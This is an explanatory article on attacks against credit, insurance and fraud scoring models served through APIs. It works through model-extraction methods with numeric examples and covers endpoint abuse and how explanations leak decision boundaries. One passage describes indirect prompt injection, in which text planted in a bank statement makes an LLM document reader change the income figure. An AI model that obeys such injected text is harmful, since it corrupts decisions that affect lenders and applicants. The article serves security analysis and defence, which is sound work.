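# Attacks on scoring models served through financial APIs: model extraction, prompt injection and endpoint abuse

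## What does a deployed scoring model expose to outsiders?

A scoring model is a program that turns data about a person, a claim or a transaction into a number or a decision. Lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, insurers to pick out doubtful claims, and payment firms to flag fraud. Firms commonly put the model behind an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends data to another and receives an answer. This lets a website, a shop's checkout or a broker's software get a score within seconds. The endpoint is the network address that receives these requests, and a query is one input sent to the endpoint and the answer returned.

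Anyone who can send queries to a deployed scoring model may be able to copy it from its answers, plant instructions in text that a language model inside the system reads, or misuse the endpoint to collect personal data, test stolen credentials or run up the operator's bill. How far these attacks succeed depends mostly on what the outsider can submit and what the system returns. Often no employee reviews the exchange. Upstart, a US lending platform, reports that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.

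### One application, from form to notice

Suppose a person applies for a $10,000 loan on a lender's website. The applicant fills in a web form with their name, address, date of birth, employment, income, and the loan's amount and purpose. The lender doesn't yet have evidence for any of this information.

Lenders usually run simple rules before any expensive step. LoanPro, which sells lending software, describes a decision engine that first applies "knockout rules" to reject minors or people outside the lender's territory. The engine then fetches data from outside vendors and runs predictive models on the result, with manual review as an optional last step. The fetching stage includes the identity lookup, where the lender compares the applicant's details with existing records. Vergent LMS, another software vendor, adds fraud databases and checks on the applicant's device to this stage. The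 applicant sees none of this stage unless the application stops there.

The lender also requests the applicant's record directly from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments, so the applicant never handles it. The lending marketplace Prosper (2025) tells investors in its prospectus that it combines a bureau score with one or more scores of its own, which it calculates from the performance of earlier, similar loans, and converts the result into one of seven letter ratings.

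To check income, the lender may also ask for a pay stub or bank statement, from which a document reader extracts the figures. Older readers only recognise printed characters. When a large language model reads the document, it is part of the scoring system, and the document's exact wording can affect its output. The applicant chooses which file to upload and can edit it beforehand. Other people can also add text to a bank statement, because the sender of a payment can usually write a reference that appears on the recipient's statement.

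The scoring model then takes the assembled fields and returns a score, such as a repayment probability of 0.81. A cut-off turns the score into a label, either approve or decline. An approved applicant sees an amount, a term and an interest rate. In the United States, a declined applicant generally receives an adverse action notice with reason codes, which are short explanations such as too much revolving debt. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* treats the notice requirements for inquiries, prequalifications and preapprovals separately, so what a rejected person learns depends partly on how far the request went.

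Loan applicants seldom see the score itself, although the interest rate often gives a rough idea of it. Business customers of fraud-scoring services see much more. MaxMind's *Overall risk score* describes a number from 0.01 to 99, where 20.00 means a 20% chance that the transaction is fraudulent. The payment processor Stripe says in *Transaction risk prevention* that merchants can read the outcome of its risk evaluation for each payment in a dashboard or through the API.

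### What the model computes

Logistic regression and decision trees are common in credit and fraud scoring. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to give a result between 0 and 1. It is the traditional basis of credit scorecards and compares well with newer methods. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model trained on nearly 400,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club. Logistic regression and a transformer (the architecture behind language models) each classified 82.6% of test loans correctly, compared with 82.2% for a conventional neural network.

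A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on one input, such as whether declared income is above $40,000 or recorded debt is below $15,000. Every path ends in a leaf that holds a score, and all applicants who reach the same leaf get that score. A small change in income therefore usually leaves a tree's score unchanged but occasionally makes it jump, whereas in a logistic regression it always moves the score a little. Many production systems add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, a method known as gradient boosting.

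A lender with only two inputs is enough to show most of what follows. Let x1 be declared income and x2 recorded debt, both in standard units: 0 is the average applicant, and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The model returns the repayment probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1·x1 + w2·x2)))

where b is the constant and w1 and w2 are the weights. Say b = 1.4, w1 = 0.6 and w2 = −0.9, and the lender approves anyone whose p is at least 0.75. The average applicant has a sum of 1.4 and a p of about 0.80, and gets the loan. Someone with average income and a debt of x2 = 1 has a sum of 0.5 and a p of about 0.62, and does not. If that person declares an income of x1 = 1 instead, the sum rises to 1.1 and p to just over 0.75, barely enough. An outsider starts without b, w1, w2 or the cut-off, and those four numbers are all there is to steal in this model.

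### Who controls which inputs

The applicant can enter any value for x1 but has little control over x2. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for financial models, makes the same distinction. It assumes a borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose or term, but cannot edit bureau records or the platform's internal features. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) uses 47 inputs from Lending Club data and holds fixed the 19 that the platform controls. For payments, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transaction frequency and device data as changeable by an attacker, and date of birth and account age as fixed.

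This line is a bit less firm than it sounds. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their simulated applicants change revolving balances and credit utilisation, which normally come from the bureau. That is defensible, because a person can pay down a card before applying. Applicants can also use "credit piggybacking", in which they pay a stranger with good credit to share a credit line. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models this as a purchase that moves a bureau score x to (x+1)/2, halfway to the top of the scale, and acknowledges that the formula is not fully realistic. Recorded debt is probably better described as slow and expensive to change than as fixed, though it is practically fixed for someone who wants to send many queries in an afternoon.

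Limiting the fields an outsider can alter sometimes protects the lender. Zeng and colleagues searched for small changes that would flip a neural network's answer while keeping the record valid. When they searched only the fields an outsider could alter, they still found an average of 2,832 successful changes on the Lending Club data. On a dataset of online payments, the same kind of limit cut the number from about 94 to 4. The protection depends on whether the model relies on fields that outsiders can alter. These searches had full access to the network's internals, so the counts are evidence of how useful it is to control an input. An outsider with access only to the endpoint would have a harder time finding such changes.

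A later income check offers limited protection. Prosper says in its partner API documentation that it verifies annual income at a later stage. A false income may well prevent the loan then, but the offers have already gone out, so a person who only wanted to see how the price responds to income already has that information.

**A broker or comparison site** has partner access, typically through a token that identifies it to the lender. Prosper's API requires twelve facts about an applicant, including name, date of birth, address, employment status and income. The reply lists offers with the annual percentage rate, term and monthly payment. If there are no offers, the reply includes a code showing whether the applicant is too young, is in a state where Prosper does no business, requested more than the state limit, or matched no offers. The partner can therefore tell whether a knockout rule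 or a later step caused the rejection, unlike an applicant who is told only "declined".

Partners also get responses quickly. Engine by MoneyLion's *API Specifications* describes a marketplace that passes one submission to several lenders. In figures from February 2025, half of the lenders' first-round responses arrived within two seconds and 95% within eight. Engine asks for the consumer's internet address and browser description to help detect fraud, but the partner's server fills in those fields, so the check depends on the partner reporting them honestly.

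In both of these APIs, the partner can enter any income, but the debt record still depends on the person named in the request, so the partner can change x2 only by submitting someone else. The partner may still know roughly what x2 is. NerdWallet, a comparison site, runs its own soft credit inquiry, which doesn't affect the person's credit score, before it matches people with lenders. Other services let the partner control more of the input. MaxMind computes its score from the transaction data that the merchant passes in, and if the two-input lender worked this way, a partner could choose both x1 and x2 freely. This arrangement exposes the model most, and much of the theory of model copying assumes it.

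A competitor has no right to access the model, but it can get access by having its staff apply for loans, paying other people to apply, or signing up as a partner. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers the general case, in which attackers may reach a model through legitimate use of its API. The competitor can then submit the same inputs as an applicant or a partner, depending on how it got access.

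Outsiders may be able to get some of the material without querying the model. Prosper sells investors notes tied to individual loans. According to its prospectus, each listing shows the rating and the Prosper Score beside the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, some bureau data, a credit-score range and a self-reported income range. Each listing therefore includes inputs and outputs of a scoring system. These data are coarse and cover only applicants who got as far as a listing, so a copy built from them would contain little information about the people Prosper turns away.

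**A criminal with stolen identities** cannot edit anyone's bureau record either, but can choose among many. In the two-input example, each identity has its own x2, and the criminal adds whatever x1 seems useful. Format checks do little to prevent this, because Engine rejects Social Security numbers that cannot exist, such as those that begin with 666, but stolen numbers are real. An honest applicant would stop before a burst of applications damaged their own credit file, but the criminal is unlikely to care about damage to the victim's.

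### Three kinds of attack

In **model extraction**, an attacker with only query access builds a working copy of the model, called a surrogate. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker records the model's answers to queries and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. A fraudster may want the surrogate mainly to test false incomes, since tests on a private copy leave no trace at the lender.

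In **prompt injection**, an attacker takes control of a language-model component by placing text in its input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside data the model was supposed to process, such as a bank statement. The attacker does not need to know b, w1 or w2. If the document reader supplies the income figure, an injected instruction can change x1 after the applicant has filled in the form, and the formula will then correctly compute a score from a false number.

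**Endpoint abuse** targets the service or the data behind it, and the attacker may have no interest in the model. In 2021, for example, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a lender's web page had exposed an Experian API that returned people's credit scores to anyone who supplied their name and address. Other attackers use an endpoint to test which stolen card details still work, or send so many requests that the operator's costs rise.

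NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on predictive models by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. It puts model extraction under privacy because it reveals confidential information about the model. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Much endpoint abuse falls into that last category, so the evidence for it comes more from incident reports than from machine-learning papers.

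Unlike all three, poisoning happens before the model goes into service, when the attacker corrupts its training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in insurance data cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. Stealing the model file is an ordinary break-in. The thief gets the exact weights without sending any queries, whereas an attacker using the endpoint has to infer them from the model's answers.

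## How can a scoring model be copied by querying it?

If a logistic regression returns its scores, an outsider who can choose the inputs can recover its exact weights with school algebra. Recovering a decision tree takes a longer search. Boosted trees and neural networks are harder still, so attackers usually train an imitation instead of solving for the original. Researchers have made each approach work on test models, with varying success. A lender's endpoint is a harder target, mainly because outsiders cannot set most of the inputs.

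### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

The S-shaped curve in a logistic regression seems to hide the sum behind the score, but anyone can undo it. For a returned probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. In a logistic regression, the log-odds equal the sum that went into the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2

The attacker chose x1 and x2 and can calculate the left side from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns b, w1 and w2. Three suitable queries are enough to find them.

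Suppose a lender has a second model that uses the same two inputs, income and debt, to predict whether a borrower will repay early. An attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x1, x2) | Returned score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b + w1 = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | b + w2 = −3 |

So b = −2, w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. The attacker can check the copy with a fourth query. At (2, −1), the copied formula gives a sum of 1 and a score of 0.7311. If the endpoint returns the same score, the model is probably a logistic regression, as the attacker assumed. Otherwise, the attacker needs another method.

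A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so copying it takes d+1 queries that vary the inputs independently. An attacker who sent (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would learn nothing about the weight on debt, because debt is 0 in all three queries. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on, even if the lender spent years collecting loan records.

Much of the later research builds on *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). They trained logistic regressions on several public and synthetic datasets and recovered them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

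They then attacked models in their own accounts on two cloud services of the time, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, which let customers train models and query them over the internet. Amazon's service made the algebra harder because, by default, it split each numeric input into bands and gave each band its own weight. The attacker first had to find the edges of the bands by varying one input until the score changed. For a model trained on Adult, a public set of census records, the attack took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and about 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on all tested inputs. Traditional credit scorecards often band their inputs too, so 1,485 queries is probably a better guide to the number needed to copy a lending model than the three above.

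### Searching a decision tree

The same algebra fails on a decision tree, whose score stays flat and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues exploited these jumps in an attack they call path-finding. It uses the returned score to identify the leaf that an input reached, and changes one feature at a time to see when the score changes.

A scoring model might be a decision tree that first tests whether income is above $40,000. Applicants at or below that figure get a score of 0.58. For everyone else, the tree tests whether debt is below $15,000, and returns 0.91 if it is and 0.74 if it isn't. The attacker knows none of this and starts by submitting an income of $50,000 and a debt of $10,000, which gets a score of 0.91.

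The attacker holds debt fixed and tries both ends of the income range. An income of $200,000 still returns 0.91, but an income of zero returns 0.58, so the tree must split somewhere between zero and $50,000. Incomes of $25,000 and $37,500 return 0.58, while $43,750 returns 0.91. Each query halves the remaining gap, and 13 queries locate the split to within $10. The attacker then returns income to $50,000 and does the same with debt, which finds the leaf at 0.74 and the split at $15,000. Finally, the attacker repeats the search from inside each newly found leaf. At an income of $30,000, changing the debt doesn't change the score, so that branch has no further splits on debt.

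The number of queries needed grows quickly with the size of the tree. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) put it on the order of l²·d·log2(R/ε), where l is the number of leaves, d the number of inputs, R the range of each input and ε the precision the attacker wants. The logarithm comes from the halving, so extra precision adds relatively few queries, while doubling the number of leaves roughly quadruples the total.

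Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree hosted on BigML and trained on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records. The tree had 26 leaves, and the basic search took 1,722 queries. A faster version took 1,150 queries and 631 seconds, most of it spent waiting for BigML to reply. The faster version relied on BigML accepting incomplete inputs. When a query left out an input that the tree needed, the tree stopped at that point and the response showed which input was missing, so the attacker could reconstruct the tree from the top down. For a larger tree with 318 leaves, the same method cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. A loan application is less likely to accept incomplete inputs. Prosper's partner API, for example, requires all twelve of its facts about the applicant.

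Path-finding can miss splits when leaves share a score. If the 0.58 leaf in the example had also returned 0.91, lowering the income would not have changed the score, and the attacker would have missed the split. One tree that Tramèr and colleagues tested had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags. The basic search produced a copy that agreed with the original on 92% of test records, while the version with incomplete inputs produced one that agreed on all of them.

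### When the endpoint returns only a label

An API can return only "approve" or "decline" instead of the score. For a logistic regression, this slows the attacker down and hides part of the model, but the attacker can still recover most of the useful part.

Suppose the early-repayment model only flags borrowers whose probability is at least 0.5. At (0, 0) there is no flag, and at (5, 0) there is one. By halving the gap again, the attacker finds that the label changes at an income of x1 = 2. With debt held at x2 = 1, it changes at x1 = 3. At both points the sum must be zero, which gives two equations:

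b + 2·w1 = 0 and b + 3·w1 + w2 = 0

Hence b = −2·w1 and w2 = −w1, so the attacker knows the weights up to a common multiplier. A model with b = −4, w1 = 2 and w2 = −2 would flag the same people, but would give the average applicant a probability of 0.018 instead of the real model's 0.119. The copy is enough to find out what income gets a loan approved, but a competitor who wants to set interest rates by risk would also need the correct probabilities.

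Lowd and Meek had published a search of this kind before 2016. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regressions, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as solving from scores. They did better by training a copy in rounds and choosing each round's queries where the current copy was least certain. With 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. Hiding the score therefore raises the number of queries needed from dozens to hundreds, which is still not many.

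Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone, but Sander and colleagues did a decade later, as a baseline for a different attack that monitors the server's processor. They ran the 2016 path-finding code on ten trees trained with BigML and withheld the confidence values. For the eight trees that returned a class label, the copies agreed with the originals on between 54% and 95% of records, and the highest figure came from a tree with only nine leaves. On a two-way decision, 54% is barely better than tossing a coin. When there are only two possible labels, many leaves return the same one, so the search often can't tell them apart and misses splits.

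The other two trees returned a number at each leaf, as a scoring model would. The search copied one of them perfectly with 28,088 queries. It failed to copy the other, which had 235 leaves and 144 inputs, within the experiment's one-hour limit. Hiding the score thus seems to protect a single tree much better than it protects a logistic regression. Coarser or noisier scores may not work as well, since they still carry more information than a label.

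### Training a surrogate

With gradient boosting, the returned score is a sum over hundreds of small trees, so it no longer identifies a leaf. When an input crosses a split in one tree, the total shifts slightly, and the attacker cannot easily tell which tree caused the change. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such combinations would resist copying better than single trees, but did not test any. However, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives algorithms that provably reconstruct boosted trees and random forests with perfect fidelity. These algorithms need counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have changed the decision. A plain score endpoint does not return them.

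An attacker can sometimes calculate a neural network's weights too. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) directly recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer. The networks they chose compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and an attacker can work out the weights of one unit from each crease. To find the creases precisely enough, the attacker needs the network's raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. An applicant who sees an interest rate, or a merchant who gets a risk score with two decimal places, receives far less detailed output.

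Without such access, an attacker usually trains a surrogate model on the endpoint's responses. The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the original. For example, a small neural network can imitate a set of boosted trees.

Queries near the copy's decision boundary help the attacker more than queries far from it. Suppose that after one round, the attacker's copy of the early-repayment model flags people when x1 − 0.8·x2 is above 1.9, while the real rule is x1 − x2 above 2. Both rules flag someone with very high income and no debt, so querying that case doesn't help the attacker correct the copy. The rules give different answers only in the narrow wedges between their boundaries. The attacker knows the copy's boundary but not the real one, so they send the next batch of queries close to the copy's. The answers show where the copy is wrong, and the attacker retrains it and repeats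 the process.

Querying near the decision boundary works well when the boundary is simple. But on small neural networks that returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues found that boundary queries gave little benefit over random ones. They needed 108,200 queries on average to reach 99.2% agreement on test records. When the networks returned scores, about 5,400 queries were enough for more than 99.9%. These networks had 20 hidden units, so copying a larger one would probably take more queries.

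Realistic inputs help as well. Most random combinations of income, age, debt and employment match no real applicant, so a surrogate trained on them is fitted mostly to people who never apply. Jagielski and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from a large stock of real but unlabelled examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training with 250 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 79.5% of test images. A method that also learned from the unlabelled photographs reached 96.4% with the same number of queries. The size of the gain may not carry over to loan records, but a rival lender already has thousands of its own application files that it could use as unlabelled examples.

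### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of how good a surrogate is, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the surrogate predicts the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original model on inputs it hasn't seen, including those the original gets wrong.

Suppose a lender's model correctly classifies 82% of borrowers, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%. The surrogate could correctly classify between 72% and 92% of borrowers, depending on whether the disagreements fall on the lender's correct answers or its mistakes. A rival who wants to lend profitably would be happy with 92%. A fraudster would care about agreement rather than accuracy, because a false application has to get past the lender's model, including its mistakes.

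High fidelity is hard to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues tested a hypothetical attacker who had the victim's own training data, among other advantages, and was copying a neural network that sorts pictures of clothing. The copy agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test pictures. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Even when the researchers matched those choices to the victim's, fidelity rose only to 93.7%. On random inputs, which don't resemble real pictures, it was about 60%.

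This ceiling applies to neural networks, but there is no reason to expect it for logistic regression. With the usual settings, logistic regression has a single best solution, so different training runs arrive at the same weights. Lenders are often advised to prefer simple models because people can explain them, but such models are also easier to copy exactly.

### Attacks without real records

An attacker without real application files has to make up applications to query the model. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) generated queries from published statistics, such as the mean and variance of each input, and matched the performance of earlier attacks that started from real samples. For lending, a national statistics office or an investor prospectus could supply such statistics.

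Two newer methods are designed to work without even the statistics. TabExtractor (Jin, Yin and Tang, 2025) generates artificial records on which the target is as uncertain as possible, so that they fall near its decision boundary. In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) argue that this leaves large areas of the input space unexplored, because the generator concentrates on a few productive regions. They present their own method as a way for firms to make a smaller version of a model when they can't share the training data, but it works just as well for stealing a model.

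TabKD first divides each input into eight bins, with edges where the target's answers change. It then trains a generator to spread its artificial records evenly over every pair of bins, so that high income with high debt appears about as often as high income with low debt, on the reasoning that a credit score usually depends on combinations of inputs. Training also rewards the generator for records on which the surrogate and the target disagree, which steers it toward what the surrogate has not yet learned. The surrogate is a neural network with a single layer of 32 units.

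Pereira and colleagues tested this on four public datasets: Adult, breast cancer diagnoses, mushrooms, and a set of 30,000 credit card holders with 23 inputs, used to predict default. They trained four kinds of target model on each dataset. TabKD had the highest fidelity of six methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and target. The results on the credit card data were as follows.

| Target model | TabExtractor, fidelity | TabKD, fidelity | TabKD, AUC |
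|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.1% | 97.0% | 65.1 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 80.1% | 88.0% | 58.6 |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 87.7% | 49.0 |
| Transformer | 81.4% | 87.1% | 52.7 |

The AUC figures in the last column make these results much less alarming for lenders than they look. AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the percent chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who paid, so guessing would score 50. The copy of the random forest agrees with the original on nearly 88% of people but ranks them no better than chance.

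This can happen because most card holders get the same label. If a model approves 88 of every 100 applicants, a program that approves everybody has a fidelity of 88%. TabExtractor's copy of the neural network seems to be close to that program. It has 90.1% fidelity, an AUC of 52.3, and an accuracy of 77.9%, which is about what one gets on this dataset by predicting that nobody will default. Another sign is that fidelity on the credit card data fell only from 88.5% to 88.0% when Pereira and colleagues replaced the learned bins with bins of equal width, while on Adult's boosted trees it fell from 81% to 42%. Fidelity among applicants near the cut-off would be far more useful to a lender, but Pereira and colleagues do not report it.

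Some of TabKD's lead over the five older attacks may come from a larger query budget. The older attacks each had 9,600 queries. Pereira and colleagues state no total for TabKD, but its training runs for 630 steps with batches of 128 records, which would be about 80,000 queries if every step used a fresh batch. They also rebuilt TabExtractor from its description because its code was not public, and the original may perform better than their version.

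An attacker with a few real records may not need these methods. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few such records and searches for the boundary between approved and declined ones, but it assumes that the endpoint returns probabilities and that the attacker knows the type of model.

### What changes at a real lender

In nearly all of these experiments the attacker could set every input, but a loan applicant can't. Suppose an applicant whose recorded debt is x2 = 1 queries the early-repayment model with different incomes. An income of 0 gives log-odds of −3 and an income of 1 gives −2. The applicant learns that w1 = 1 and that b + w2 = −3, but can't separate b from w2. That is enough to predict the applicant's own score at any income, but not the scores of people with other debts. Path-finding has the same limitation, since the applicant sees only the branches open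 to someone with that debt.

A partner such as a comparison site can submit many people, which in principle solves the problem. The equations work with any d+1 people who are different enough, not just neat inputs like (0, 1), but the partner must know every input exactly, and it usually won't. It may have its own credit inquiry for each person, but the lender may use another bureau's file, pull the file on another day, or add internal features that outsiders don't know about. Jagielski and colleagues suspect from early tests that not knowing a model's inputs is not a serious limitation for attackers. That seems too optimistic for credit models, because the list of inputs to a credit score is often a trade secret, whereas anyone can see what goes into an image classifier.

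With inexact inputs, the partner would have to fit a surrogate to a large number of cases and accept some error. A partner may already have those cases. A comparison site that forwards thousands of real applications and records the offers collects realistic inputs and the lender's answers in the normal course of business, without sending any suspicious queries. This is probably the most practical way to copy a lender's model, and it looks quite unlike the attacks in the literature. However, the surrogate would copy the whole pipeline. If a knockout rule rejects an applicant before the model runs, the surrogate learns the rule and the model together, unless the response distinguishes between them as Prosper's codes do.

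Merchants who query a fraud-scoring service face fewer of these obstacles because they supply the transaction data themselves. The main thing they don't know is any history that the service looks up on its own.

Price alone is unlikely to stop an attacker. In 2016, BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 for 1,000 queries, so 9,600 queries would have cost at most $48. Even at $1 per query, the bill would be $9,600, which a competitor might well accept. Time is not much of an obstacle either, since 9,600 consecutive queries at two seconds each take a little over five hours. The main expense for an attacker posing as an applicant is finding people, because each new debt record requires another identity. Query caps add to that expense.

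Retraining makes a copy outdated, and it can also introduce errors into an attack that is still under way. Suppose the lender updates the early-repayment model after the attacker's second query, and b moves from −2 to −1.8. The third query then returns log-odds of −2.8, and the attacker concludes that w2 is −0.8 when it is really −1. The attacker could detect the change by sending the first query again. For a logistic regression, starting over takes only d+1 queries. An attacker who needed tens of thousands of queries to imitate a set of boosted trees would have to decide whether a slightly outdated copy is good enough. For many purposes it probably is, since lenders do not usually change how they assess debt from one month to the next.

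None of these studies documents an outsider copying a production credit, insurance or fraud score by querying it. The attackers owned the models they targeted on BigML and Amazon, and Pereira and colleagues trained their own targets on public data. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write that attackers have reconstructed financial risk models through systematic queries, but the sentence cites two references and names no company, date or loss, so it is weak evidence. The lack of a public case is not very reassuring, because a partner that trains a surrogate on its own logs leaves nothing unusual at the lender's endpoint, and a lender that found out would have little reason to announce it.

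## Do the reasons given to applicants make copying easier?

The short reasons that US lenders send to declined applicants reveal very little about a scoring model, but fuller explanations can reveal a lot. If a lender tells an applicant exactly what would have changed the decision, it reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. With some models, one such answer is enough to work out the whole boundary. Other explanations mostly contain information that an attacker can get elsewhere, although they look just as risky.

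### What lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle declined applicants to specific reasons. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send a notice with the main reasons or instructions for requesting them. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A lawful notice can therefore leave out every weight and threshold in the lender's model.

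The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a bureau's credit score when it refused someone to disclose that score and the key factors behind it. The bureau score is usually an input to the lender's own model, so the notice may reveal an input that an outsider could not otherwise see.

EU law goes further, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a mathematical formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show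 the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to information.

Since 20 November 2026, national rules under the new Consumer Credit Directive have also let consumers who went through an automated credit check ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. None of these laws requires a lender to publish its model's weights, though the 2025 ruling pushes lenders toward explanations that reveal the most about the decision boundary.

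### Reason codes and feature attributions

The first two-input lender had b = 1.4, weights of 0.6 on income (x1) and −0.9 on recorded debt (x2), and a cut-off of 0.75. It declines someone with average income and a debt of x2 = 1, and could explain that refusal in several ways:

| Explanation | What the applicant would receive | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Recorded debt" | Debt counted against this applicant |
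| LIME | "Debt above 0.67", with a negative weight | Roughly how much debt matters here |
| SHAP | Income 0, debt −0.9 | The exact weight on debt |
| Gradient | Income 0.141, debt −0.212 | Both weights, if the score is known |
| Counterfactual | "Approved if debt were 0.335" | A point on the decision boundary |

Even reason codes can reveal the relative weights of factors if the lender lists the codes in order of importance. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. In the example, a debt of x2 = 1 lowers the applicant's score by 0.9. A declared income of x1 = −1.5 lowers it by the same amount, so income becomes the first reason when the declared income falls below −1.5. An applicant who finds this threshold by trying different incomes learns that debt weighs 1.5 times as much as income.

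Stealing a model through the reasons given to applicants would be slow. An attacker needs about ten refusals to find precisely where the reasons switch order, may wait a month for each notice, and has to guess how the lender ranks its reasons. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 13 studies of model extraction through explanations, none of which uses the kind of reason codes lenders send. A lender could remove most of the signal by listing the reasons alphabetically.

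SHAP and LIME are common tools for feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to a result. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. For a logistic regression, if SHAP works on the log-odds and treats the inputs as independent, each contribution is the weight times the input's distance from its average. A debt of x2 = 1 therefore gets exactly −0.9. If the attacker applies again with an income of x1 = 0.5, SHAP returns 0.3 for income, which reveals that weight too.

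LIME creates many variations of one application, collects the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. By default, it first divides each numeric input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the people in some background data. If debt follows a bell curve, the top bin starts at 0.67. That figure depends only on the background data, so it would be the same for any model. An applicant who reads "debt above 0.67" might mistake it for the lender's limit, which is actually 0.335 at average income.

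### Gradients

A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. For a logistic regression, it equals p(1 − p) times the weights, where p is the score. The declined applicant has p = 0.6225, so p(1 − p) is about 0.235. Dividing the gradient (0.141, −0.212) by 0.235 gives the weights, 0.6 and −0.9, and the log-odds of the score then give b = 1.4. One query is therefore enough to recover the whole model, whereas solving from scores alone takes d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs.

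In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) recovered a simple classifier of handwritten digits with one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary ones. For a more complex network on the same digits, they reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 ordinary ones. On two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over nearby inputs, a common way to make explanations cleaner, made practically no difference to the attack.

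Lenders have no reason to send gradients to applicants, but a developer might leave a diagnostic tool that returns them switched on at an endpoint that partners can reach. Gradients reveal little about decision trees, because a tree's score is flat almost everywhere, which makes its gradient zero there.

### Counterfactuals

An exact counterfactual is the original application with the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it must lie on the decision boundary. If it lay further inside the approved region, a smaller change would have been enough.

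In the example, the cut-off of 0.75 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.099. At average income, approval therefore requires 1.4 − 0.9·x2 to be at least 1.099, so x2 can be at most 0.335. When the lender replies "you would have been approved if your debt were 0.335", the applicant learns that (0, 0.335) is on the boundary. If the same person applies again with a declared income of x1 = −1, the lender gives a debt of −0.332 instead. Two points determine a straight line, so the applicant now knows that the lender approves applications when x1 − 1.5·x2 is at least −0.502.

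This gets around the main obstacle to copying a lender's model, because the counterfactuals supply debt values that the applicant can't enter.

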